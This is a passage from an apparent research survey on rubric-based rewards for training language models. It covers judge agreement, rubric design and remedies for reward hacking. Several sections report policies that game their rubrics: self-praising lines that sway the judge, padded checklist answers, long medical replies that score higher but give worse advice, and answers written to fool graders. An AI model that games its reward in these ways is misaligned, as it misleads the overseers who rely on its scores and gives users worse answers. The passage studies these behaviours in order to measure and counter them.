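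Rubric-ARM's invented rule about multiplying an annual amount directed the judge to a figure that didn't exist. A general criterion such as "the calculation is correct" would have given the judge less guidance, but it would not have caused this error.

The vagueness that people usually criticize in general criteria leaves a knowledgeable judge free to notice errors nobody anticipated. A specific criterion limits that freedom, which helps a weak judge if the criterion is right but does harm if it is wrong and the judge would have known better.

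### Which questions favour which design

The better choice seems to depend on how much the requirements vary between questions and on whether the judge can work them out unaided.

Question-specific criteria are most useful when an answer depends on facts that the judge lacks and can't find in the question, such as the first dose of bicarbonate or a shop's 30-day return period. A general accuracy criterion applies to these facts but doesn't help the judge check them. But the rubric generator needs a reliable source for them, such as a reference answer or the shop's policy. Without one, it may have no more information than the judge, and a confident mistake in the rubric is worse than a vague criterion.

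The advantage of question-specific criteria is less clear for explicit instructions, because the judge can read those in the question. Question-specific criteria led by nine points on IFEval in the ARES experiment, but by only 0.4 in AMARIS. The policy in AMARIS had less to gain, because it had already had instruction training and scored 77.3% before the experiment. Li's examples of general criteria don't include following instructions, but a shared rubric could require an answer to obey every explicit constraint in the prompt, and a capable judge could then find the constraints itself. A separate criterion for each constraint is probably most useful with a weaker judge, which may overlook one item in a long list.

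General criteria work better than question-specific ones when questions share a method, as in web search. They let the system learn from many questions what good work looks like, and they are available even when all attempts at a question succeed or all fail. They work best alongside a separate check on the answer, because an agent can search carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Neither design did clearly better in the creative writing experiments. In AMARIS, the shared rubric was 0.6 points ahead on one writing benchmark and 0.6 behind on the other. In ARES, the shared rubric was about one point ahead. For creative writing, a developer might reasonably start with general criteria, since they take less work to write and are less likely to penalise an unexpected but good idea.

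Many requests combine these cases. Suppose a user wants a polite letter of no more than 200 words disputing a bank charge. General criteria can cover the tone, and a program can check the length. The deadline for a dispute depends on the bank's rules, so checking that the letter cites it correctly requires a question-specific criterion written by a person or model that has read those rules.

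## How consistently each design is graded

A rubric can test the right things and still give an unreliable reward if one judge gives an answer 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Vague criteria allow such differences, so question-specific rubrics should produce more consistent scores. Some experiments support this, but writing a new rubric for every question introduces another kind of inconsistency.

### Four measurements

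Researchers check grading in four ways, and a rubric can do well on one and badly on another.

- Repeatability: the same judge grades the same answer with the same rubric several times.
- Agreement between judges: different models grade the same answer with the same rubric.
- Agreement between rubrics: a generator writes several rubrics for one question, and a judge grades the same answers with each.
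- Agreement with people: researchers compare the judge's verdicts with those of human graders.

The first three can be perfect while the fourth is poor. If the reference answer to the bicarbonate question had mistakenly recommended 780 mEq, a criterion requiring that dose would still be clear, and every judge would apply it the same way every time. A generator that read the same reference answer would probably write the same criterion again, but a physician would reject every answer that met it.

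A fixed list of general criteria has nothing to regenerate, so agreement between rubrics matters mainly for question-specific and layered designs.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often just because they both mark most answers as met. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Let p_o be the share of verdicts on which the judges agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one marks the criterion as met. Then

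$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the following invented example, judges A and B grade 100 answers on two criteria.

| Criterion | Both say met | Only A says met | Only B says met | Both say unmet | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is polite | 82 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
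| The answer recommends about 150 mEq | 42 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

Each judge marks 90 of the 100 answers as polite, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Their actual agreement of 84% is barely higher, and κ is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11. On the dose criterion, each judge marks half the answers as meeting it, so the same 84% is well above the 50% expected by chance.

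Kappa is more useful than raw agreement for judging a training signal, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers. Of the 18 answers that at least one judge marked as impolite, both judges marked only two. Policies trained with judge A and judge B would therefore learn quite different things about politeness. Kappa also depends on how many answers meet the criterion, so values from different sets of answers are hard to compare.

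### Repeating the judge and replacing it

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) present *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of 284 software engineering tasks, each with a rubric written by experts. To measure repeatability, they had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times. All five runs agreed on 99.2% of 510 criteria, and the average κ between runs was 0.983. Agreement was lower when three models from different companies graded the same answers. Over 1,306 verdicts, κ between pairs of judges ranged from 0.739 to 0.837, so repeating only one judge would have missed most of the inconsistency.

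Small disagreements between judges matter more under some aggregation rules than others. In SWE Atlas, an answer passes only if it meets every required criterion. With ten criteria per answer, two judges who disagreed independently on 5% of criteria would agree on all ten for only about 60% of answers. With an equally weighted sum, one changed verdict would move the score by a tenth. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep the judge's version fixed and to compare models only under the same judge.

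They attribute the agreement between judges to criteria that each test one thing and need no outside context. But reviewers had also removed any criterion that at least two of three experts found invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. The study shows that judges can apply carefully screened question-specific criteria consistently, but it had no general rubric for comparison, so it doesn't show that they would apply general criteria less consistently. In the audit by Roy's team, judges agreed most on a rubric with only four broad criteria. One possible reason is that judges form similar overall impressions of an answer and grade every broad criterion by that impression.

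The type of verdict affects repeatability too. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges grade a sample of items three times. For news summaries from the SummEval collection, the judges rated four general qualities from 1 to 5. Repeated ratings differed in 2% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at a setting that minimises randomness, and in 25% for GPT-6 Luna. On yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench, the same judges' repeated verdicts differed in 0% to 9% of comparisons. Both sets of criteria apply to many items, so the rubric's scope doesn't explain the difference. A five-point scale leaves more room for small differences between repeated ratings.

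Training with a different judge may also produce a different policy. When Gunjal and colleagues varied the judge, the four policies trained with question-specific rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, and the four trained without rubrics scored between 0.220 and 0.254. The researchers conclude that rubrics make training more consistent across judges.

However, the range narrowed only from 3.4 points to 2.9, and the narrowing depends entirely on the 7-billion-parameter judge. Among the other three judges, the range grew from 0.5 points without rubrics to 2.9 with them, so rubrics didn't make the stronger judges more interchangeable. Differences of this size may also be noise, and the experiment had no general rubric for comparison.

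### Regenerating the rubric

A question-specific rubric shifts some decisions from the judge to the rubric generator, which may make them differently each time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measures the variation from both the judge and the generator on the same tasks. Each task is to write a patch, a set of changes to existing code that fixes a reported problem. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the unfixed code and writes a rubric, typically of about ten yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then judges the patch using the problem description and the criteria, without seeing their weights. The score is the usual normalised weighted sum.

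The researchers first kept the rubrics fixed and had the judge grade 400 patches from 100 tasks five times each. They then had the agent write three independent rubrics for each task and graded patches with all three.

| What changed | Standard deviation of a patch's score | Agreement on the order of patches (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge graded again with the same rubric | 0.0200 | 0.96 |
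| The agent wrote a new rubric | 0.0814 | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as within one. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two gradings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.74 would mean that a new rubric reversed about 13% of pairs, and a τ of 0.96 would mean that rerunning the judge reversed 2%.

Gerek and colleagues explain the difference by treating a rubric as a sample of a task's requirements. Two reasonable samples can differ. For example, one rubric for the bicarbonate question might require a repeat blood test while another leaves it out. An answer that omits the test would then score higher under the second rubric, however carefully the judge reads it.

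This has a practical consequence for anyone who wants to spend more computation on a better score. Let σ_G be the standard deviation that comes from the generator and σ_J the one that comes from the judge. If the errors are independent, averaging over m rubrics with n gradings each gives a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{mn}$$

The measured standard deviation of 0.0814 includes some variation from the judge, and removing that leaves a σ_G of about 0.079. Grading five times with one rubric barely helps, since the standard deviation is still about 0.079. Grading once with each of three rubrics lowers it to about 0.047. Neither approach can correct a mistake that all the rubrics share.

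GRPO cancels a uniform change in strictness, but not a change in the order of the answers. The four patches for each task in this experiment were also relatively easy to rank, because they were the known correct patch and the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring attempts. Sixteen answers from one policy would usually be closer in quality, so a new rubric would probably reverse the order of more pairs.

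Errors in individual rubrics may still average out over a large training set. With each of the three sets of rubrics, patches that passed the software tests scored higher than patches that failed in 82% to 84% of comparisons on average. The sets performed almost equally well even though the scores of individual patches moved by about 0.11 between rubrics.

Scores can change even when the rubric and the model stay fixed. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, the average scores of 107 of the 400 patches moved by more than 0.10. The judge's five verdicts on a criterion also differed more often, in 6.9% of cases instead of 4.8%, and it generated about ten times as much text.

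### Agreement with human graders

*Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the most direct comparisons between general and question-specific rubrics. It grades two sets of student programs. The first has 80 answers to a Java exam question in which students filled in seven parts of a template. The second has 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website, three correct and three faulty for each problem. Two final-year students graded every program together, using a rubric specific to its question.

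GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini graded the programs, and a majority vote determined the marks. With the general rubric, the models gave marks from 0 to 4, which the researchers rescaled to match the human marks. With the question-specific rubrics, they gave marks for individual steps. The table also includes CodeJudge, an existing method that uses no rubric. The correlations measure how closely the models' marks followed the human ones.

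| Method | Java exam, correlation | Java exam, κ | Algorithms, correlation | Algorithms, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric (CodeJudge) | 0.717 | 0.433 | 0.423 | 0.406 |
| General rubric | 0.904 | 0.512 | 0.562 | 0.156 |
| Question-specific rubrics | 0.900 | 0.545 | 0.825 | 0.646 |

The two designs did about equally well on the Java exam, but the question-specific rubrics did much better on the algorithm problems. The exam template left students little choice, and the judges had a model solution to compare against under both designs. An algorithm problem often has several good solutions, so a single model solution helps less. For example, a student can check whether two words are anagrams by counting the letters or sorting them. The rubric for this problem lists separate steps for three approaches, and a model first identifies which one the student used.

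The size of the advantage is uncertain for two reasons. The human graders used the same question-specific rubrics as the models, so part of the agreement comes from a shared marking scheme. The κ values also depend on how tied marks were split. Pathak and colleagues sorted the marks by rank into five equal groups before calculating κ, which can put equal marks in different groups, as happens in an example in their paper. Half of the algorithm solutions were correct, so many must have tied for full marks. The correlations don't have this problem, and they are still much higher with the question-specific rubrics.

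Writing tasks give a similar result. In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) had a model write five criteria for each request and a judge score answers from 1 to 10 on each criterion. For comparison, experts wrote one set of criteria for all requests and a separate set for each domain, such as law or advertising. Five trained annotators compared pairs of answers to 300 requests, and the researchers measured how often the judge agreed with them.

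| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every request | 69% | 65% |
| The same within a domain | 40% | 59% |
| Written for each request | 79% | 87% |

The criteria for single requests did best with both judges, but the domain criteria did worse than the ones that applied to every request, so narrower criteria weren't always better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the requests within each domain were too varied. A criterion that suits a contract may be wrong for a policy briefing, although both belong to law and politics, whereas clarity suits both. The criteria also differed in source as well as scope, since experts wrote the fixed ones and a model wrote the others. Switching from human-written to model-written criteria can hurt results, as RubricBench showed when people using model-written rubrics did far worse than people using human-written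 ones.

The two judges' agreement with people differed by eight points with criteria written for each request and by four with the universal criteria. Better agreement with people can therefore come with a larger difference between judges.

General criteria can also produce good agreement when experts write them carefully. HealthBench includes 34 consensus criteria, each applying to a whole group of conversations. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on clinical language models, tested a judge, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgements about these criteria, each labelled by two to five physicians. It measured agreement with macro F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for "met" and "unmet", so a judge can't do well by marking everything as met. Gemma-4-31B agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, scoring 0.698 compared with 0.672.

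Even with that level of agreement, judges are not interchangeable. When Gemma graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the consensus criteria, the score was 6.4 points below OpenAI's published one. HealthBench's original grader was GPT-4.1, so the change of judge probably explains much of the gap, although the two teams may also have graded different answers. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only on scores from a single grader.

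Disagreement among the physicians limits what such comparisons can show. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes about 82% of the variation in their labels to the individual case, rather than to consistent differences between physicians or criteria. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked information the physicians needed. A more precise criterion can't supply a missing test result, so some disagreement would remain under either design.

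In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) compared GPT-4o with four physics instructors on grading handwritten exam answers. Agreement was high for strong and weak answers and lower for partly correct ones. A detailed checklist for each part of the problem gave more consistent scores than broad ratings of skills such as choosing the right equation. But the researchers tried each rubric on a different set of ten answers, so the answers graded with the checklist may have been easier to grade.

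### Clearer wording without better agreement

Rewriting a criterion may reduce disagreement among judges. Han and Kim tested whether it also brings the judges' grades closer to people's. They used rubrics from SummEval, USR (a collection of ratings of chatbot replies) and HealthBench's consensus criteria. These criteria all apply to many items, so the experiment concerns the general design.

An editor model split the broader rubrics into narrower criteria, for a total of 75. Five judges graded a development set, and the researchers ranked the criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote the most disputed criteria, using the items the judges disagreed on and the judges' explanations. As a control, the editor rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. Neither procedure used human labels.

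The researchers measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's α, which resembles κ but can handle five judges and ordered ratings. On SummEval, α rose from 0.577 with the original rubric to 0.646 after they clarified the disputed criteria. It was 0.572 in the control, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed criteria. Agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.501 before and 0.494 after, a difference that could easily be chance.

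This is probably because a criterion can be clarified in more than one way. Suppose some judges think a relevant summary must cover the article's main point, while others think it must leave out minor details. If an editor rewrites the criterion to specify either meaning, the judges will agree. But if the human experts had the other meaning in mind, the judges will agree on the wrong standard.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher for the control than for the clarified version, but the evidence for a real difference is weak because every confidence interval includes zero. Clarification also had no clear effect on agreement between judges on HealthBench and USR. The HealthBench test was weak, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

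Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then asking people what those criteria should mean. Roy's team similarly used recorded human preferences to decide which mined criteria to keep. A developer using question-specific rubrics would have thousands of criteria to clarify.

Some disagreements have simpler causes, such as a grader recording the wrong verdict. An answer fails one HealthBench criterion if it asks the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed this criterion but then marked the criterion as met. Writing criteria that state what a good answer does, rather than what it must avoid, may prevent such mistakes.

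### Grading criteria together or separately

A judge can apply a whole rubric in one call or make a separate call for each criterion. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested both methods on 250 answers to 50 detailed instructions. Three experts had given each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 under a general rubric and had also answered yes-or-no questions written for each instruction. The table gives Kendall's τ between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, and each row compares scores from the same kind of rubric.

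| Rubric and method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| General rubric, one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Question-specific criteria, separate calls | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Question-specific criteria, one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Grading all the criteria in one call sharply reduced agreement because both judges answered "yes" too often. With separate calls, the distribution of their answers was closer to the experts'. Even so, the question-specific criteria did not beat the overall score. The table can't establish which design is better, because its rows use different human judgements as their standard, but it does show that specific criteria aren't automatically better.

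On student essays, separate calls usually helped Llama, but GPT-4o sometimes did better with one call. For the content of one set of essays, for example, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.652 with one call and 0.610 with separate calls. Adding context and three graded examples to the separate calls helped GPT-4o in every case, but lowered Llama's agreement on several qualities. Huynh and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test a rubric with the judge and kind of task they intend to use it for.

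On the Java exam, separate calls had the opposite effect. When Pathak and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the whole rubric at once, its agreement with the human marks was κ = 0.598. With one criterion per call, κ was 0.302, and the average mark was about 11.5 points below the human average on a 35-point scale. The judge tended to reject a step unless the code met the criterion completely, despite instructions to grade liberally.

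Separate calls may have made the judge stricter in both studies. Stricter grading would bring its scores closer to human judgments if it had been too lenient, as with the detailed instructions, and further from them if it had been about right, as with the Java exam. The correlation with human marks on the exam also fell, from 0.912 to 0.742, so the separate calls changed the ranking of the answers as well as their average mark.

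### When scores must be comparable across questions

GRPO works without scores that are comparable across questions, but a developer needs comparable scores to set a single pass mark, filter training data by score or report a benchmark average.

In Gerek and colleagues' experiment, a pass mark of 0.8 would reject many good patches and accept many bad ones. The experiment included 500 known correct patches, each the fix that the software's maintainers had accepted. A quarter of these scored below 0.74, 9% scored below 0.5, and only 12% met every criterion. Some low scores may reflect real flaws in a patch or mistakes by the judge, and others an overly strict rubric. Of the patches that failed the tests, 18% scored at least 0.836, the average for patches that passed.

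The same problem can affect data filtering. Wu and colleagues used question-specific scores to select 12,000 writing examples from 24,000. If the generator wrote demanding criteria for one request and lenient criteria for another, the filter could drop a good answer to the first and keep a mediocre answer to the second. Models trained on the selected half scored 8.49 out of 10 on WritingBench, while models trained on all the data scored 8.45 and 8.46. Filtering apparently did no harm, but without a run on a randomly chosen half, there is no way to tell whether the selected examples were better or half the data was enough.

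A developer with several answers to each question can avoid the problem by keeping the best answer to each one instead of every answer that scores above 0.8. With only one answer per question, a general rubric is the more natural choice because its criteria and weights are the same for every question. The judge may still apply them unevenly. A judge that is weak in medicine might give full marks for correctness to the answer recommending 780 mEq, but catch a much smaller mistake in an answer about history. A pass mark for a general rubric therefore needs to be tested against human grades in each subject.

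Benchmarks can compare models fairly with question-specific rubrics if every model answers the same questions and the developers keep the rubrics and the judge fixed, because an unusually strict rubric then lowers every model's score on that question. HealthBench and SWE Atlas both use fixed rubrics. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the effect of variation between generated rubrics. If that variation is independent from task to task, a standard deviation of 0.0814 on one task shrinks to about 0.004 in an average over 500 tasks, but only to 0.026 over ten.

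In a layered rubric, general criteria, such as a ban on unsafe advice, can determine which answers are acceptable, and question-specific criteria can then rank the acceptable answers to each question. Whether an answer passes then depends only on the general criteria, which are the same for every question.

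## How training against a rubric can raise scores without better answers

Training a policy against a rubric nearly always raises its score on that rubric. The sign of reward hacking is a widening gap between the training score and an independent measure of quality. A constant gap may only mean that the training judge is lenient. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant, so it can't explain why a second judge's scores fall while the first judge's rise.

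Scores can rise without better answers for two reasons. The judge may give credit for criteria that the answers don't meet, which a stronger judge can detect using the same rubric. Or the answers may meet the criteria and still be worse, which someone can detect only by grading them on other criteria or without a rubric.

### Cheap credit under each design

Broad principles tend to reward answers that only sound compliant. If a rubric asks for a well-organised answer, a policy can earn credit by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever follows it. Yang's team note that this trick raises scores on every question that shares the criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a cruder version, in which the policy praises its own answers. A line such as "The following advice is the most relevant" can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant.

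Narrow checklists tend to reward long lists. *Rubric Dropout* includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The answer is between one and four years, yet the rubric has 16 criteria, including ones that require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and a separate section on the upper age limit. Two criteria ask for a short, focused answer, but a rambling answer could fail both and still meet the other 14.

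### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the effect of long checklists on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical questions, using the usual weighted sum as the reward. They then gave its answers to HealthBench conversations two scores. The first used the criteria that physicians had written for each conversation. The second, which the paper calls appropriateness, used HealthBench's general consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, so a difference between judges can't explain a gap between the scores.

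Training raised the score on the specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The pattern was the same in all three training runs and with an 8-billion-parameter policy. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation. One of those criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

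The direction of the change is more certain than its size. When scored by a judge from the same model family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did, but was clearly worse on complex responses.

Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The judges disagreed about science, but both preferred the trained model's answers in writing and dialogue, so rubric training does not always make answers worse.

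The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The last two columns show rewards that group the criteria, as the next section explains.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
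| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing alone changes the reward by about a point, so deleting the key advice did not clearly lower the reward under the weighted sum. If the effects are additive, a policy could delete the advice, name one more item and gain about six points.

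### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, scores criteria in groups. Before training, a model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. The judge then gives one verdict per group, awarding the group's combined weight only if the answer meets all its requirements. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that reduces the group's credit to zero, such as delaying urgent care.

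In the bicarbonate rubric, the criteria on the formula and the patient's values could form a calculation group with a weight of 1.7, and the other five a treatment group with a weight of 3.6. The answer that recommends 780 mEq earns 0.32 under both the weighted sum and the grouped reward. If the policy learns to mention the risks of overcorrection and the severity of the acidosis but still recommends 780 mEq, the weighted sum rises to 0.55, while the grouped reward stays at 0.32.

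More generally, let p_i be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, W the total weight and W_g the weight of the group g that contains the criterion. If the policy meets criteria independently, raising p_i increases the expected reward at these rates:

$$\text{weighted sum: } \frac{w_i}{W} \qquad\qquad \text{grouped: } \frac{W_g}{W}\prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose the policy recommends the right dose 10% of the time and always meets the other three treatment criteria. The incentive to mention overcorrection is then 0.17 under the weighted sum but 0.07 with grouping.

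Credit still adds up across groups. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59 and explaining the possible causes has 118, so an answer that misses the emergency can still earn 75% of the credit. The failure clauses can also be too strict. In this rubric, an answer that sends the patient straight to hospital loses all the credit for the emergency group if it doesn't add that the patient shouldn't eat or drink.

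### Comparison with simpler remedies

The researchers compared ProRubric with several simpler changes, using the 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Score on specific criteria | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
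| Weighted sum, strong penalty for change | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Adjusting the weights didn't help either. That run tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical (13.5% of the total), ignored those tagged as duplicates (11.3%) or formatting (7.2%), and penalised needless tests, which 2.6% were tagged as calling for. If every criterion had started with the same weight, the critical ones would still have accounted for only about 38% of the available credit after the tripling.

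The strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model preserved appropriateness mostly by preventing the policy from learning. ProRubric did better with a weaker penalty, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on the specific criteria. The weighted sum scored only 27.9 and 27.7 with the same penalty.

In medicine, implicit aggregation (a single overall score for the original checklist) did as well as ProRubric, so a developer of a medical model may not need to regroup the checklist items. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness on a separate test, compared with at most 3.2 for the alternatives.

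The researchers blame the weighted sum, and report that earlier work by Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that leave out important failures. One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that both matter. They kept the weighted sum but added one general criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did when they grouped the original criteria. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method, because it is close to what the appropriateness score measures. The result is still evidence for layered rubrics, since one broad principle limited a fault that about 30 narrow criteria had encouraged.

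Ordinary fine-tuning taught the policy a lot while keeping its answers at least as appropriate as the untrained model's, which none of these rewards did. The researchers trained the same model on RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the score on the specific criteria was about the same as ProRubric's. They didn't try training on randomly chosen answers, so it's unclear how much the rubrics contributed. Fine-tuning also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

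### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Yang's team studied judges that give too much credit. They trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers against the same criteria.

The 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 88% of the positively weighted criteria as met, compared with 49% for Claude. Almost all the disagreements were over criteria that only GPT-4o-mini marked as met, which made up 41.5% of the total, compared with 2.5% that only Claude did.

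Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise two identical answers could earn different rewards, and GRPO would treat one as better than the other. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra compute.

The intended effect is to make any one criterion a less reliable source of reward. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, and let δ_k be answer i's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out independently, the answer's lead over its group, u_i = Σ w_k δ_k, has this mean and variance:

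$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 1 on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

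The table gives Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size and test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
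| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers ran 50% dropout twice with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and the second run averaged 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score, probably because too little of the rubric remained. The gains in science are larger and more consistent.

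Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science, the largest policy fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 22 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so stopping training early would work about as well as dropout if a developer knew when to stop. Finding the peak requires an independent judge such as Claude, which costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

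Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout drops similarly worded criteria as a group, which removes the requirement half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across all six settings. However, the largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where Block Dropout had scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout in an earlier pair of runs.

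Yang's team also tested a simplified version of the reweighting method from Tyagi and colleagues, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. The model trained with it scored 27.0% on the medical test, lower than the run with no remedy. This fits the earlier concern that such methods don't separate useful criteria from ones that the judge applies badly.

Randomly dropping rubric criteria during training does little to discourage answers that read like long checklists. An answer that mentions everything will score well on any random half of the rubric, so training doesn't reward the policy for being more selective.

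### Limiting what the judge can get wrong

A developer can also try to prevent the judge's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a system from Huawei for questions about images. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a count, a language model only extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge grades the other criteria.

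Neither model receives the image, and the extractor doesn't receive the correct value. If it did, it might output that value even when the answer doesn't contain it. Failing an essential criterion sets the whole reward to zero, much as violating a red line overrides style in OpenRS.

The researchers tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, with 250 of each of four kinds. The last three columns show how often it gave undeserved credit to answers of three of these kinds.

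| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No limits on what it sees | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed. It was highest for the grader without program checks, even though that grader was easier to fool than the full system. Developers who choose a grader by its accuracy on ordinary answers could therefore miss a weakness that the model will learn to exploit during training. The full system still gave undeserved credit on 18% of the hostile tests.

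On 15 visual benchmarks, the system averaged 77.7 to 78.2 across three training datasets. Training only on automatic checks of the final answer gave averages of 76.4 to 77.4, and the untrained model scored 73.5. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary rubric reward, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards improved training.

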